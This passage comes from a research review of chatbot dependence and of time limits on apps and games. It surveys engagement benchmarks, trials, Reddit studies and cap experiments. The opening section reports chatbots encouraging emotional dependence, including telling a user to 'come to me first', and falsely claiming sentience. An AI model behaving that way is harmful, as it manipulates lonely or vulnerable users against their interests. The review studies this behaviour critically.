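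*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from four companies in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. Another language model played four adult users, including a recently widowed man and a computer science student. In most conversations, the user grew steadily more attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. Two judges, one of them the model that played the users, scored each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

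Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average score, 0.14, and an older, fast version of Grok had the highest, 0.99. The second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but its highest score was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with seven times for the first judge, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. In one conversation, a user was handing over more and more decisions, and Grok 4.1 Fast told them to "come to me first". Such encouragement could bring someone back more often without making any single session longer. The scoring scheme includes distress at the end of a session, which is the behaviour closest to what the farewell study examined, but counts it together with other unprompted emotional remarks.

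Two older tests produced similar results with less realistic material. Huang and colleagues point out that DarkBench (2025) uses artificial prompts. INTIMA consists of 368 single messages, and Singh and colleagues report that the models tested, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 4, mostly replied in ways that reinforced companionship.

Some of these behaviours are associated with longer conversations in real use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to be longer when chatbots falsely claimed to be sentient. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, since people who are falling for a chatbot probably have more to say to it anyway.

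In the CoMPASS test, large and small models from the same company scored similarly, and Singh and colleagues conclude that a company's choices in the later stages of training affect such behaviour more than a model's size does. Neither CoMPASS nor EUDAIMONIA can show whether the companies rewarded engagement. Whatever the cause, a company can change the behaviour quickly. The rate of broken rules in the EUDAIMONIA test fell from 67.3 per cent for Grok 3 to 13.8 per cent for Grok 4.7, released 19 months later.

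## Whether heavy chatbot use is compulsive

Compulsive use involves both loss of control and harm. A chatbot reply that delays a goodbye by a minute is very different from a habit that someone cannot break. Randomized trials have mostly tested for harm, while the evidence on loss of control comes mainly from questionnaires and people who describe themselves as addicted.

### Trials of regular chatbot use

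*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They divided the participants at random into nine groups. A third of the participants typed, a third heard a neutral voice and a third heard an engaging one. Within each third, some could talk about anything, some got a daily prompt on a personal topic and the rest got one on a non-personal topic.

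Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever group they were in.

This second finding is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about, but participants chose whether to stop after five minutes or go on for thirty. Suppose 20 of 100 participants go through a break-up during the month, feel lonelier and start chatting for 20 minutes a day while everyone else stays at five. At the end, the heavy users will be lonelier than the rest even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not fix this, because the break-ups came later.

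The correlation is also weak. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano discuss the trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They put the regression coefficients between −0.06 and 0.03 and describe them as small. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less. Since every group used the chatbot, it may not have caused these changes.

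Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days on either the companion app Replika or word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. The 31 chatbot users with the poorest mental and social health reported no greater impact on their social lives than the other 47, though a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

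After one week, the chatbot users felt a stronger need for company than the word-game players (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end of the third. This result is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may have made people more sociable or left them wanting something it could not provide.

Participants used their assigned activity on 6.6 days a week, but the researchers paid bonuses for regular use, so this is not evidence of a habit. Their behavior after the payments stopped is more informative. Most of the word-game players went back to their games, but most of the chatbot users did not go back to Replika. In a five-week study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, researchers encouraged the 89 active users to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot every day. These users grew more attached to the chatbot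 but not more dependent on it.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing whether a chatbot's design can create dependence, because they varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, was higher with the warmer versions. It also rose by about 2 points out of 100 a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters scored almost 9 points higher on reliance on the chatbot than those assigned to discuss politics.

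At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. They had reported more separation distress than those who left without saying goodbye, 66 points compared with 36. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version of the chatbot. The typical model released in 2025 was between that version and the trial's neutral version in warmth.

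The trial's most alarming figure, that 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, is a poor estimate of how many people became dependent. The researchers sorted participants into four groups according to whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. If both trends were pure noise, about a quarter of participants would still land in each group.

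The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more reliable. When the chatbot was warm and the conversations were emotional, as they often are on companion apps, there was one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people, about twice the rate for warmth alone.

However, the trial found little sign of harm. Warm and cold versions of the chatbot had the same effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the conversations may have failed to help them rather than harmed them.

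A larger trial had a less reassuring result. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment from CESifo, a Munich-based research network, that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier even if they feel better about the conversation. Because it had so many participants, it could detect smaller effects than the earlier trials could.

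### Trials that took chatbots away

The opposite experiment is to have regular users stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited people who used ChatGPT as their main assistant, for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers asked one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and checked the list of recent ChatGPT conversations for violations. As the title indicates, people who stopped for longer became less lonely and spent more time with others.

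Because the people who stopped for two weeks were chosen at random, this result is stronger evidence that everyday chatbot use can replace some human contact than the correlation in Fang and colleagues' trial. One possible reason is that someone who cannot ask ChatGPT how to word an awkward email may ask a colleague instead.

But the trial provides little evidence about compulsion. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, and 2,895 qualified. Anyone who could not face two weeks without a chatbot would probably have turned the offer down. The block also made stopping much easier, so the result does not show whether participants could have stopped by willpower alone.

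*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a much smaller study, focused more on the urge itself. Eleven knowledge workers recruited in South Korea tried to go without language models for four working days. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt like using one, and could ask for a blocking extension if they found it too hard to resist. Recording urges separately from use is a good way to study compulsion, because usage logs don't show the urges people resist. However, the researchers asked for at least five entries a day, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how often people felt an urge. Some urges may also have come from wanting to finish a work task rather than from compulsion.

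### People who say they cannot stop

None of these trials recruited people because they were struggling to stop. The most detailed accounts from such people are on Reddit. Shen and colleagues sorted the posts in their study into three types, and 79 posts also judged whether an attempt to cut down had helped:

| Type | Posts | What the person does | What seemed to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Lives in stories with fictional characters | Writing, drawing, gaming and other hobbies |
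| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Treats the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist | Spending more time with people |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Asks question after question | Too few reports to tell |

The remaining posts did not fit clearly into any type. Roleplay was the largest group, although most research on chatbot dependence deals with companionship. Twenty-two of the roleplay posts mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, a tendency to fantasize so much that it disrupts daily life. These people had a problem before they found chatbots, which then made their daydreams more vivid and interactive.

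Some posts describe compulsive use in the strict sense. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 45 described failed attempts to cut down and 63 described conflict with other parts of life, such as schoolwork. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and came back each time. The most common symptom, preoccupation with the chatbot, appeared in 109 posts, but on its own it could also be a sign of an absorbing hobby.

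Just trying to quit or use the chatbot less, often by deleting the app, was the most common strategy and the least reliable. It helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Finding a substitute worked much better for roleplayers: 18 reported that it helped and one that it failed. Those who missed their stories could, for example, write them without a chatbot or join a fan community. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who tried it, but none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are small, and people who succeeded may be more likely to post about it. Still, the results suggest that a time limit may work better for people who have something else to do with the time.

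Teenagers describe similar experiences. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), researchers at Drexel University analysed 318 Reddit posts about dependence on Character.AI, written by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. One teenager described lying in bed and skipping meals to continue their stories. Another stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to the app. Some tried similar apps but missed the characters they had left behind, which is consistent with attachment to a particular character rather than to chatbots in general.

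Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports evidence of all six standard components of addiction across the posts, including relapse after days or weeks away, though not necessarily all six in any one teenager. About a quarter of the posts suggested the writer had used the app for emotional or psychological support. The researchers recommend easier ways to leave a conversation, and think usage tracking and personalized limits could also help.

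Both research teams chose posts because their writers complained of dependence, so neither study can show how common the problem is. The researchers also couldn't check the writers' ages, how long they spent on the apps or what happened to their schoolwork. But unless a great many of the writers made things up, the posts show that some people want to stop using chatbots and find that they can't.

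### The dispute over "chatbot addiction"

Some psychologists think it is premature to call heavy chatbot use an addiction. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) noted that researchers had already developed at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, a behaviour should count as an addiction only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and they found no such evidence for chatbots. They worried that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

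The criteria for drug addiction can mislead when applied to a chatbot. A drug user who has developed tolerance and needs a growing dose would agree that they use more than they used to. A student who uses ChatGPT more each month would also agree, but may just have discovered that it can explain statistics too.

Adding the answers into a single score can also misclassify people. Suppose a scale has six yes-or-no questions and counts four yeses as addiction. It would count someone as addicted if they often think about a chatbot, use it to cheer up, use it more than last year and miss it when the internet is down, even if they have come to no harm and never failed to stop. But a person whose work is suffering and who has tried and failed to quit might answer yes only to those two questions, and the scale would miss them.

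Social media researchers face the same difficulty. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) draws on an international survey of school-aged children and challenges the use of a single total score to separate problem users from everyone else. Researchers also use these scores to estimate how common the problem is, so a flawed scale can make it look far more widespread than it is.

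Chatbot researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some papers on "dependence" defined it as compulsive use, others as addiction or over-reliance, and several gave no definition. The reviewers had to regroup the studies by what their questions actually measured: compulsive use, emotional dependence, or handing too much thinking over to AI. A student who stays up all night with a companion app has a different problem from one who writes badly without ChatGPT and may need more writing practice.

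Almost all of the 37 studies used surveys, and most surveyed people only once. In the studies of compulsive use, people with higher scores tended to be more depressed, lonelier and more socially anxious. They may have turned to chatbots because they were unhappy, or the chatbots may have made them unhappier, and researchers cannot tell which from a single survey.

In reply to the critics, Shen and colleagues agree that researchers should not turn everyday behaviour into a disorder, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. They cite the Reddit posts as examples of the harm that the critics said was missing, and note that gaming disorder is still controversial although it is an official diagnosis.

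The posts answer part of the criticism because they strongly suggest that some people lose control of their chatbot use, but they are not the robust evidence that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues asked for. For that, clinicians would need to interview users and confirm that they are impaired, ideally also drawing on usage logs and accounts from people who know them. Researchers would also need to follow users over time to see whether the problem lasts after the novelty wears off.

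Whether heavy chatbot use is compulsive matters a great deal for diagnosis and treatment, but less for time limits. If a person wants to use a chatbot less and keeps failing, a limit may be worth trying whether or not the problem counts as a disorder.

### How common compulsive use is

Most regular users of companion chatbots do not seem to spend extreme amounts of time on them. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 adults who had used one at least weekly for a month or more. According to MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?*, 15 per cent used it daily, 42 per cent used it a few times a week, and more than 90 per cent kept their sessions under an hour. The most common reason for starting was curiosity about the technology, and about 12 per cent started for companionship.

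These sessions are much shorter than the 90 minutes that Chai's founder describes as typical of its users. Chai may attract heavier users, and people who take paid online surveys may differ from people who spend their evenings on a companion app. The participants also estimated their own use, and such estimates are often inaccurate.

Liu and colleagues found that people with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, with a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in loneliness between people. How often people used the chatbot made no significant difference. The researchers also identified seven kinds of user, and similar patterns of use were associated with greater social confidence in some groups and a risk of isolation in others.

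Using ordinary assistants for company is fairly common but mostly occasional. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, which used a representative sample of British adults, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most of these users had turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT, so rules that covered only companion apps would miss much of this use.

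*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion to Fang and colleagues' trial, found that people with very high use reported more signs of dependence. The study combined an automated analysis of over 4 million conversations with a survey of more than 4,000 users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and detection methods, and would miss people who compulsively write stories or look things up without feeling attached.

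Many people also stop. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed active Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 108 no longer used chatbots at all. But 63 per cent of the original participants did not reply, and they may have been either more or less likely to have quit. Those who stopped may have lost interest easily or struggled for months, and only those who lost interest easily would be evidence against the idea that chatbots are hard to give up.

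Lonely people, people with depression or social anxiety, and those already prone to excessive daydreaming seem most at risk. Dagnino and colleagues also list being young and being male as risk factors for compulsive use, but 20 of their 37 studies sampled college or university students and 17 took place in China, so the pattern may not hold for other groups or countries. There is especially little evidence on children and younger teenagers, whom most of the proposed laws are meant to protect. The Drexel study shows that some of them struggle to stop, but not how common this is.

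Compulsive chatbot use appears to be real but limited to a small minority of users. The evidence is consistent with anything from a fraction of a per cent to several per cent of adults who use chatbots regularly, and the share could well be higher on companion apps. A better estimate would come from asking a random sample of users whether they had tried and failed to cut down and what harm their use had caused, then comparing their answers with several months of their usage logs.

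## Trials of daily caps and break reminders

Many people struggle to cut down by willpower alone, as the Reddit users in Shen and colleagues' study found. Caps and reminders provide outside help, ranging from a message the user can swipe away to a block on the phone's whole internet connection. The main trials concern social media and phones, and usually measured time spent and mood rather than loss of control.

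### Break reminders

In December 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, a reminder that suggested a pause after a teenager had spent a set time on the app. At the 2026 trial of the states' case against Meta, lawyers produced an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used the feature, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri told the court that the messages had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

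At the launch, Mosseri had written that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. Both figures can be true if, out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 turn the reminder on and about 16 of them keep it. The 90 per cent figure covers only people who had already decided they wanted a reminder, so it is weak evidence about everyone else.

Instagram made Take a Break the default for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after its launch, according to The Jerusalem Post. That solved the problem of uptake, but Ortutay and Grantham-Philips point out that teenagers who don't want a break can still swipe the message away. Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, testified that the feature was "designed to fail", according to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026). George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's safety features, told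 the court that turning them on by default would have caused a "notable negative impact" on engagement. If Volichenko is right, the features would have reduced use at least somewhat.

The uptake figures show that few teenagers choose a reminder, but they don't measure how many minutes a reminder saves those who see one. California requires chatbots to show minors a reminder every three hours. That would be too late for most sessions if teenagers resemble the adults in Liu and colleagues' survey, who rarely chatted for more than an hour at a time.

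### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok gave users under 18 a default daily cap of 60 minutes. When they reach it, they must enter a passcode to continue, according to The Daily Star's *Leaked TikTok Court Docs Reveal Time Limit Tool Failed*. Teenagers can enter the code themselves, so the cap is a soft limit that takes slightly more effort to dismiss than Instagram's message.

In a TikTok experiment, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by only 1.4 per cent, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to a complaint by the state of Kentucky quoted in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The complaint also alleges that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut use by more than 10 per cent, or about 11 minutes. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that one of TikTok's measures of success was whether media coverage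 of the tool improved public trust in the platform. Kentucky was suing TikTok and had a strong reason to select damaging passages, but the result is consistent with a TikTok project manager's written statement that the "goal is not to reduce time spent".

A small average effect can reflect a larger effect on a few people. If one teenager in ten stopped 15 minutes earlier because of the prompt and the rest entered the code and carried on, the average would fall by 1.5 minutes. But people who find it hard to stop are probably the most likely to enter the code.

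### Caps set by researchers

Researchers have also simply told people to use social media less. In the best-known trial, published in 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania had 143 students monitor their own use for a week. They then told a randomly chosen group to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat for three weeks. Those students became less lonely than the others, and the ones who began with high levels of depression became less depressed. According to The Hospitalist, anxiety and fear of missing out fell in both groups, which suggests that tracking one's use may help by itself.

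Hunt's group reported similar benefits for the most depressed students in 2021, with a 30-minute cap, and in 2023, with a one-hour cap. Other researchers then failed to repeat the 2018 result. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada, with 873 young adults in total.

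The first three experiments took place in late 2022 and involved 644 iPhone users under 30. Participants used social media normally for a week. For the next three weeks, some carried on as usual while others had to keep their three most-used social apps under 30 minutes a day. Everyone sent in weekly screenshots of the phone's own usage record. The researchers also tried several variations:

- In the first experiment, with 190 undergraduates, one group could interact only with people they knew offline. Another had a generous cap of three hours, to test whether monitoring alone would help.
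- The second, with 213 people who were not students, compared those who used their real names and photos online with those who were mostly anonymous.
- The third, with 241 students and non-students, let one group apply the cap to the three apps they thought affected their mental health most. They largely chose the apps they already used most.

Participants with a 30-minute cap cut their daily use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Of the 346 people in time-limit groups who sent later data, 10 per cent stayed under 30 minutes in at least one week, and fewer than 5 per cent did so in two, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026). None of the variations meaningfully improved depression, anxiety, loneliness or other measures of wellbeing.

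In the fourth experiment, the researchers raised the cap to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders to 229 young adults. More than half of those with a cap did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. The capped group's use did not fall significantly more than the control group's, and again their wellbeing was no better.

Hardly any of the young adults in these experiments kept to the strict cap they were given. The experiments are therefore good evidence that telling young adults to keep to such a cap doesn't work, but they reveal little about what would happen if people did keep to it. Hunt's 2018 participants started at about an hour a day, so a 30-minute cap meant halving their use, whereas the Carleton participants started at nearly three hours and would have had to cut five-sixths.

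Motivation may also explain part of the difference. Howard says there is no reason to expect a limit to work for young adults who are not especially motivated to change. Trials with people in distress have had better results. *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues* (Dolan, PsyPost, 2024) reports that a one-hour cap for three weeks reduced depression, anxiety and fear of missing out in young adults with emotional distress. In the same article, Davis, one of the researchers, said that participants improved more than the control group even though many often missed the target. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes another trial of a one-hour cap, which found less loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety.

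In a two-week experiment with 230 college students, those given a 30-minute daily cap on social media and automated reminders became less anxious, depressed and lonely, according to Neuroscience News' *Limiting Social Media Use Boosts Mental Health*. The students knew which group they were in, so their expectations may explain part of the improvement.

That problem is worse in studies without a control group. HealthDay's *One Week Less on Social Media Linked to Better Mental Health* (2025) describes a one-week study in which 295 volunteers aged 18 to 24 cut their social media use from just under two hours a day to about 30 minutes. Madhyamam's *Minimal social media for a week tied to better mental health* reports that their symptoms of depression fell by 24.8 per cent and their anxiety symptoms by 16.1 per cent, but their loneliness did not change. The study shows that willing volunteers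 can cut their use sharply for a week, but it was not a randomized trial.

People may find it easier to keep to a cap based on their own past use. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which participants either gave up their smartphones for a week, used them for an hour less each day or carried on as usual. Life satisfaction rose and depression and anxiety fell in both restricted groups, but four months later the benefits were larger and more stable in the group that had only cut an hour a day. The trial relied on participants' own estimates of their phone use.

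Another experiment measured something closer to compulsive use. In *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, one group used their phones for an hour less a day for two weeks, another exercised for 30 minutes more, and a third did both. Cutting phone time reduced problematic use more than exercise did. Adding exercise seemed to ease the discomfort people felt when they first cut down. The roleplayers on Reddit similarly found it easier to give up chatbots when they had another hobby.

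Dolan cites a 2025 analysis that pooled 32 randomized trials and found that restricting social media modestly improved wellbeing on average, but other reviews put the effect near zero. A small average gain would make sense if many participants had no problem to begin with.

### Caps that people set themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people choose their own caps. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded every five seconds what was on the phone's screen. The economists focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants initially used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

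The economists wanted to separate habit from lack of self-control, since both can lead to heavy use. By their definition, people have a habit if using an app today makes them want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem if they use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who plays the piano every evening and is glad of it has a habit but no self-control problem, and the reverse is true of someone who drinks too much at one wedding a year.

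To detect habit, Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group to cut back for three weeks, at $2.50 for each hour saved, and then kept recording after the payments stopped. Without a habit, people should have gone straight back to their old level, because cutting down no longer earned them anything. In fact the effect faded slowly:

| Period | Reduction compared with the control group |
|---|---|
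| Three weeks with payment | 56 minutes a day (39 per cent) |
| First three weeks without payment | 19 minutes a day |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes a day |

People with perfect self-control would also take the money, so the response to payment isn't enough to identify a self-control problem. The economists therefore let a separately randomized group set a daily cap on each app, starting the next day. People who trust their future choices have no reason to do this, because a cap can only take options away. Yet 89 per cent of the group set caps that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such caps in the last three weeks. They were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the function for three weeks.

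With the caps, people used the six kinds of app for 22 minutes less a day over 12 weeks, a cut of 16 per cent. The reduction was still 19 minutes a day in the final week, so novelty cannot explain much of it. People would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day if they had always kept to the caps they chose. Most of the shortfall came from a "snooze" function that gave them more time.

Much of the time saved went to other apps and devices. People with caps spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps on the same phone and, by their own estimates, about 4 more minutes on the six kinds of app on other devices. Their net saving was about 6 minutes a day. The paid group showed no detectable shift to other apps and reported using the six kinds of app less on other devices too. The economists don't know why the two groups differed.

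Caps also slightly reduced signs of compulsion. Both the caps and the payments lowered participants' scores by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on two sets of questions about problems such as losing sleep to their phones, using them longer than intended and failing to cut down. The payments raised general wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly by improving concentration. The caps raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Neither had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

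These averages include many people with little to gain. On an index that combined all the survey results, the benefits were two to three times larger for people who started with more signs of addiction than for those with fewer, and likewise for people who most wanted to restrict their use. These differences are the best evidence that voluntary caps can help the people who need them.

Allcott and colleagues also estimate how much use people would avoid if they had no self-control problems. Habit makes this figure larger than the direct effect of the caps, because less use now means less desire to use the apps later. After the payments stopped, the effect fell from 19 to 12 minutes, or to about 63 per cent of its previous size. If it kept shrinking at that rate every three weeks, the reductions in all later periods would add up to 19/(1 − 0.63), or about 51 minutes, on top of the original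 56. By this rough calculation, each minute cut would eventually reduce use by about 1.9 minutes, and a permanent cut of 22 minutes would grow to about 42.

The economists' full model predicts a reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use, in an ideal case. No cap has achieved that reduction. The effect of the caps shrank slightly over the 12 weeks instead of growing, perhaps because people lost motivation.

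The experiment also tested the caps under favourable conditions. The surveys guided people through setting them, and the economists think that merely offering the caps would have achieved less. The participants were adults, aged 34 on average, who took part in the early months of the pandemic. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suggest that voluntary caps may suit teenagers less well, because teenagers may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them and so may not want a cap.

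### Two weeks without mobile internet

The strictest limit in these trials blocked all internet access on the phone. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), participants installed an app that turned off both Wi-Fi and mobile data. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. One randomly chosen group used the block for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so each group served as a comparison for the other.

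Many participants found the block too demanding. Of the 467 people who committed to it, 266 set up the app, and only 119 kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The block was strict while it was on, but participants were free to turn it off.

Even so, phone use fell sharply. The first group's average dropped from 314 minutes a day to 161, while the average for the group still waiting fell only from 336 to 322. When the first group had internet access again, its average rose to 265 minutes, 49 below where it started. These averages come from people who stayed in the study and sent screenshots, so they probably overstate the effect on all 467 participants.

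Participants' wellbeing, mental health and performance on an attention test all improved during the block, and these results include people who switched it off early. The test required them to concentrate on a repetitive task, so unlike the questionnaires it did not depend on their own assessment of how they were doing. Participants also reported more self-control, more sleep and more time spent on offline activities, such as meeting people and exercising. They said they watched and read less media across all their devices, which suggests they did not simply move everything to a laptop.

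Castelo and colleagues report a gain in mental health of 0.56 and describe the effect on symptoms of depression as larger than that of antidepressants in pooled trials. They calculated these effects by dividing the average change by how much the change varied between people, which gives a large number even if everyone improves by about the same small amount. Allcott and colleagues compared treated people with a control group on a different scale, so their 0.04 for caps is not directly comparable with the 0.56. Expectations may also have contributed to the improvements Castelo and colleagues found.

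The people who dropped out had started with worse mental health and weaker attention than those who finished. A strict block may therefore work well for people who can tolerate it, but many of those who most need help may drop out.

### Why some caps worked better

| Limit | How people could get past it | Change in daily use | Control and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | Enter a passcode | 1.5 minutes less | No figures |
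| 30-minute cap set by the Carleton researchers | Ignore it | 12 to 29 minutes less | Wellbeing no better |
| Self-set cap | Snooze it, usually after a delay | 22 minutes less | Slightly fewer signs of addiction |
| Payment to cut back | Give up the money | 56 minutes less | Slightly fewer signs of addiction, slightly better wellbeing |
| Block on mobile internet | Turn off the block | 153 minutes less | Better wellbeing, attention and self-control |

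The Carleton caps and the self-set caps in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced use by similar amounts, although the first count as a failure and the second as a success. The Carleton researchers had asked for a reduction of two and a half hours, so a cut of 12 to 29 minutes looked hopelessly small. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment chose targets they found acceptable and still missed them by more than half.

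The two sets of results on wellbeing are compatible too. The self-set caps improved wellbeing by only 0.04 standard deviations, if at all. An experiment with two groups of 100 people, about the size of Bradley and Howard's second experiment, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.04 would take nearly 10,000 people in each group. The null results therefore rule out a large benefit from small cuts, but not a slight one.

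Whether people accept a limit seems to matter more than who sets it. People in Hunt's trials and the distress trials did not choose their caps, but many had a reason to want less social media or a target they could meet. TikTok's default limit applied to everyone, including teenagers who did not want to stop. Defaults avoid the low uptake of Instagram's reminder, but they can't motivate people to respect a limit they can dismiss in a few seconds.

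The effort needed to get past a limit probably matters too. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues recommend that regulators consider default limits that users can adjust or turn off. TikTok's result suggests that such defaults would achieve little if users could dismiss them immediately, as they can with most of the tools built into phones. Allcott and colleagues propose a short delay instead. Someone who reaches a 30-minute cap on Instagram could request more time but would have to wait two minutes for it. People whose temptation passes during the wait would stop, and those with a good reason to continue would lose only two minutes.

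A short delay before people can extend a cap is attractive for compulsive use because it does not rely on self-control when temptation is greatest. It also avoids the all-or-nothing restriction that many people in Castelo and colleagues' trial abandoned. But it could fail for people whose urge lasts longer than the delay. The economists can test this because they randomly assigned people with self-set caps to have no delay, a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or no way to extend the cap. They are analysing the differences in a separate paper. Because the groups differ only in how hard the cap was to override, comparing them will show the effect of that difficulty much more clearly than comparing TikTok's teenagers with adults who volunteered to give up mobile internet.

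## Overnight curfews and playtime laws

The adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment chose their own caps, but some governments have set limits for all minors. South Korea and China began with limits on online games, and Britain and most US states have since turned to limits on social media. None of them assigned the limits at random, so the evidence comes from interviews with families and comparisons between age groups and over time.

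### South Korea's midnight shutdown

From November 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korean law required companies to lock players under 16 out of online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Companies checked players' ages through their national registration numbers, and parents could not lift the block. The law left out smartphone games, which were just becoming popular, and children could get around the block by logging in with a parent's number.

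Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy*, used a national survey of school students from 2011 to 2015 to compare under-16s, whom the law covered, with 16- and 17-year-olds, whom it did not. Changes in the older group show roughly what would have happened without the law, so the researchers attributed only the difference between the two groups' changes to the law. They found that the law reduced internet use slightly at first, but the effect did not last, and they judged it too small to matter in practice. They found no meaningful improvement in internet addiction or sleep. In another evaluation, Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) estimated that the law increased sleep by about a minute and a half a night.

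This method works only if the two age groups would have changed in the same way without the law. Smartphones were spreading quickly in those years, and if younger teenagers got them later than older ones, their internet use would have risen later too, with or without the law.

Averages can also hide the effects of a rule about games after midnight, because most 14-year-olds are asleep by then. If 5 per cent of them used to play for an hour after midnight and the law made all of those players sleep instead, average sleep would rise by only three minutes. The Korean studies therefore make a broad benefit for teenagers very unlikely, but they provide much less evidence about the few who played through the night.

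When South Korea abolished the shutdown, it kept a voluntary system in which families can ask game companies to block the hours they choose.

### China's playtime limits

China's first attempt to limit minors' playtime, in 2007, cut in-game rewards instead of locking players out. After three hours of play in a day, a minor's character earned half the usual points and items, and after five hours it earned nothing. Children could avoid the penalty by switching to another game or using an adult's identity.

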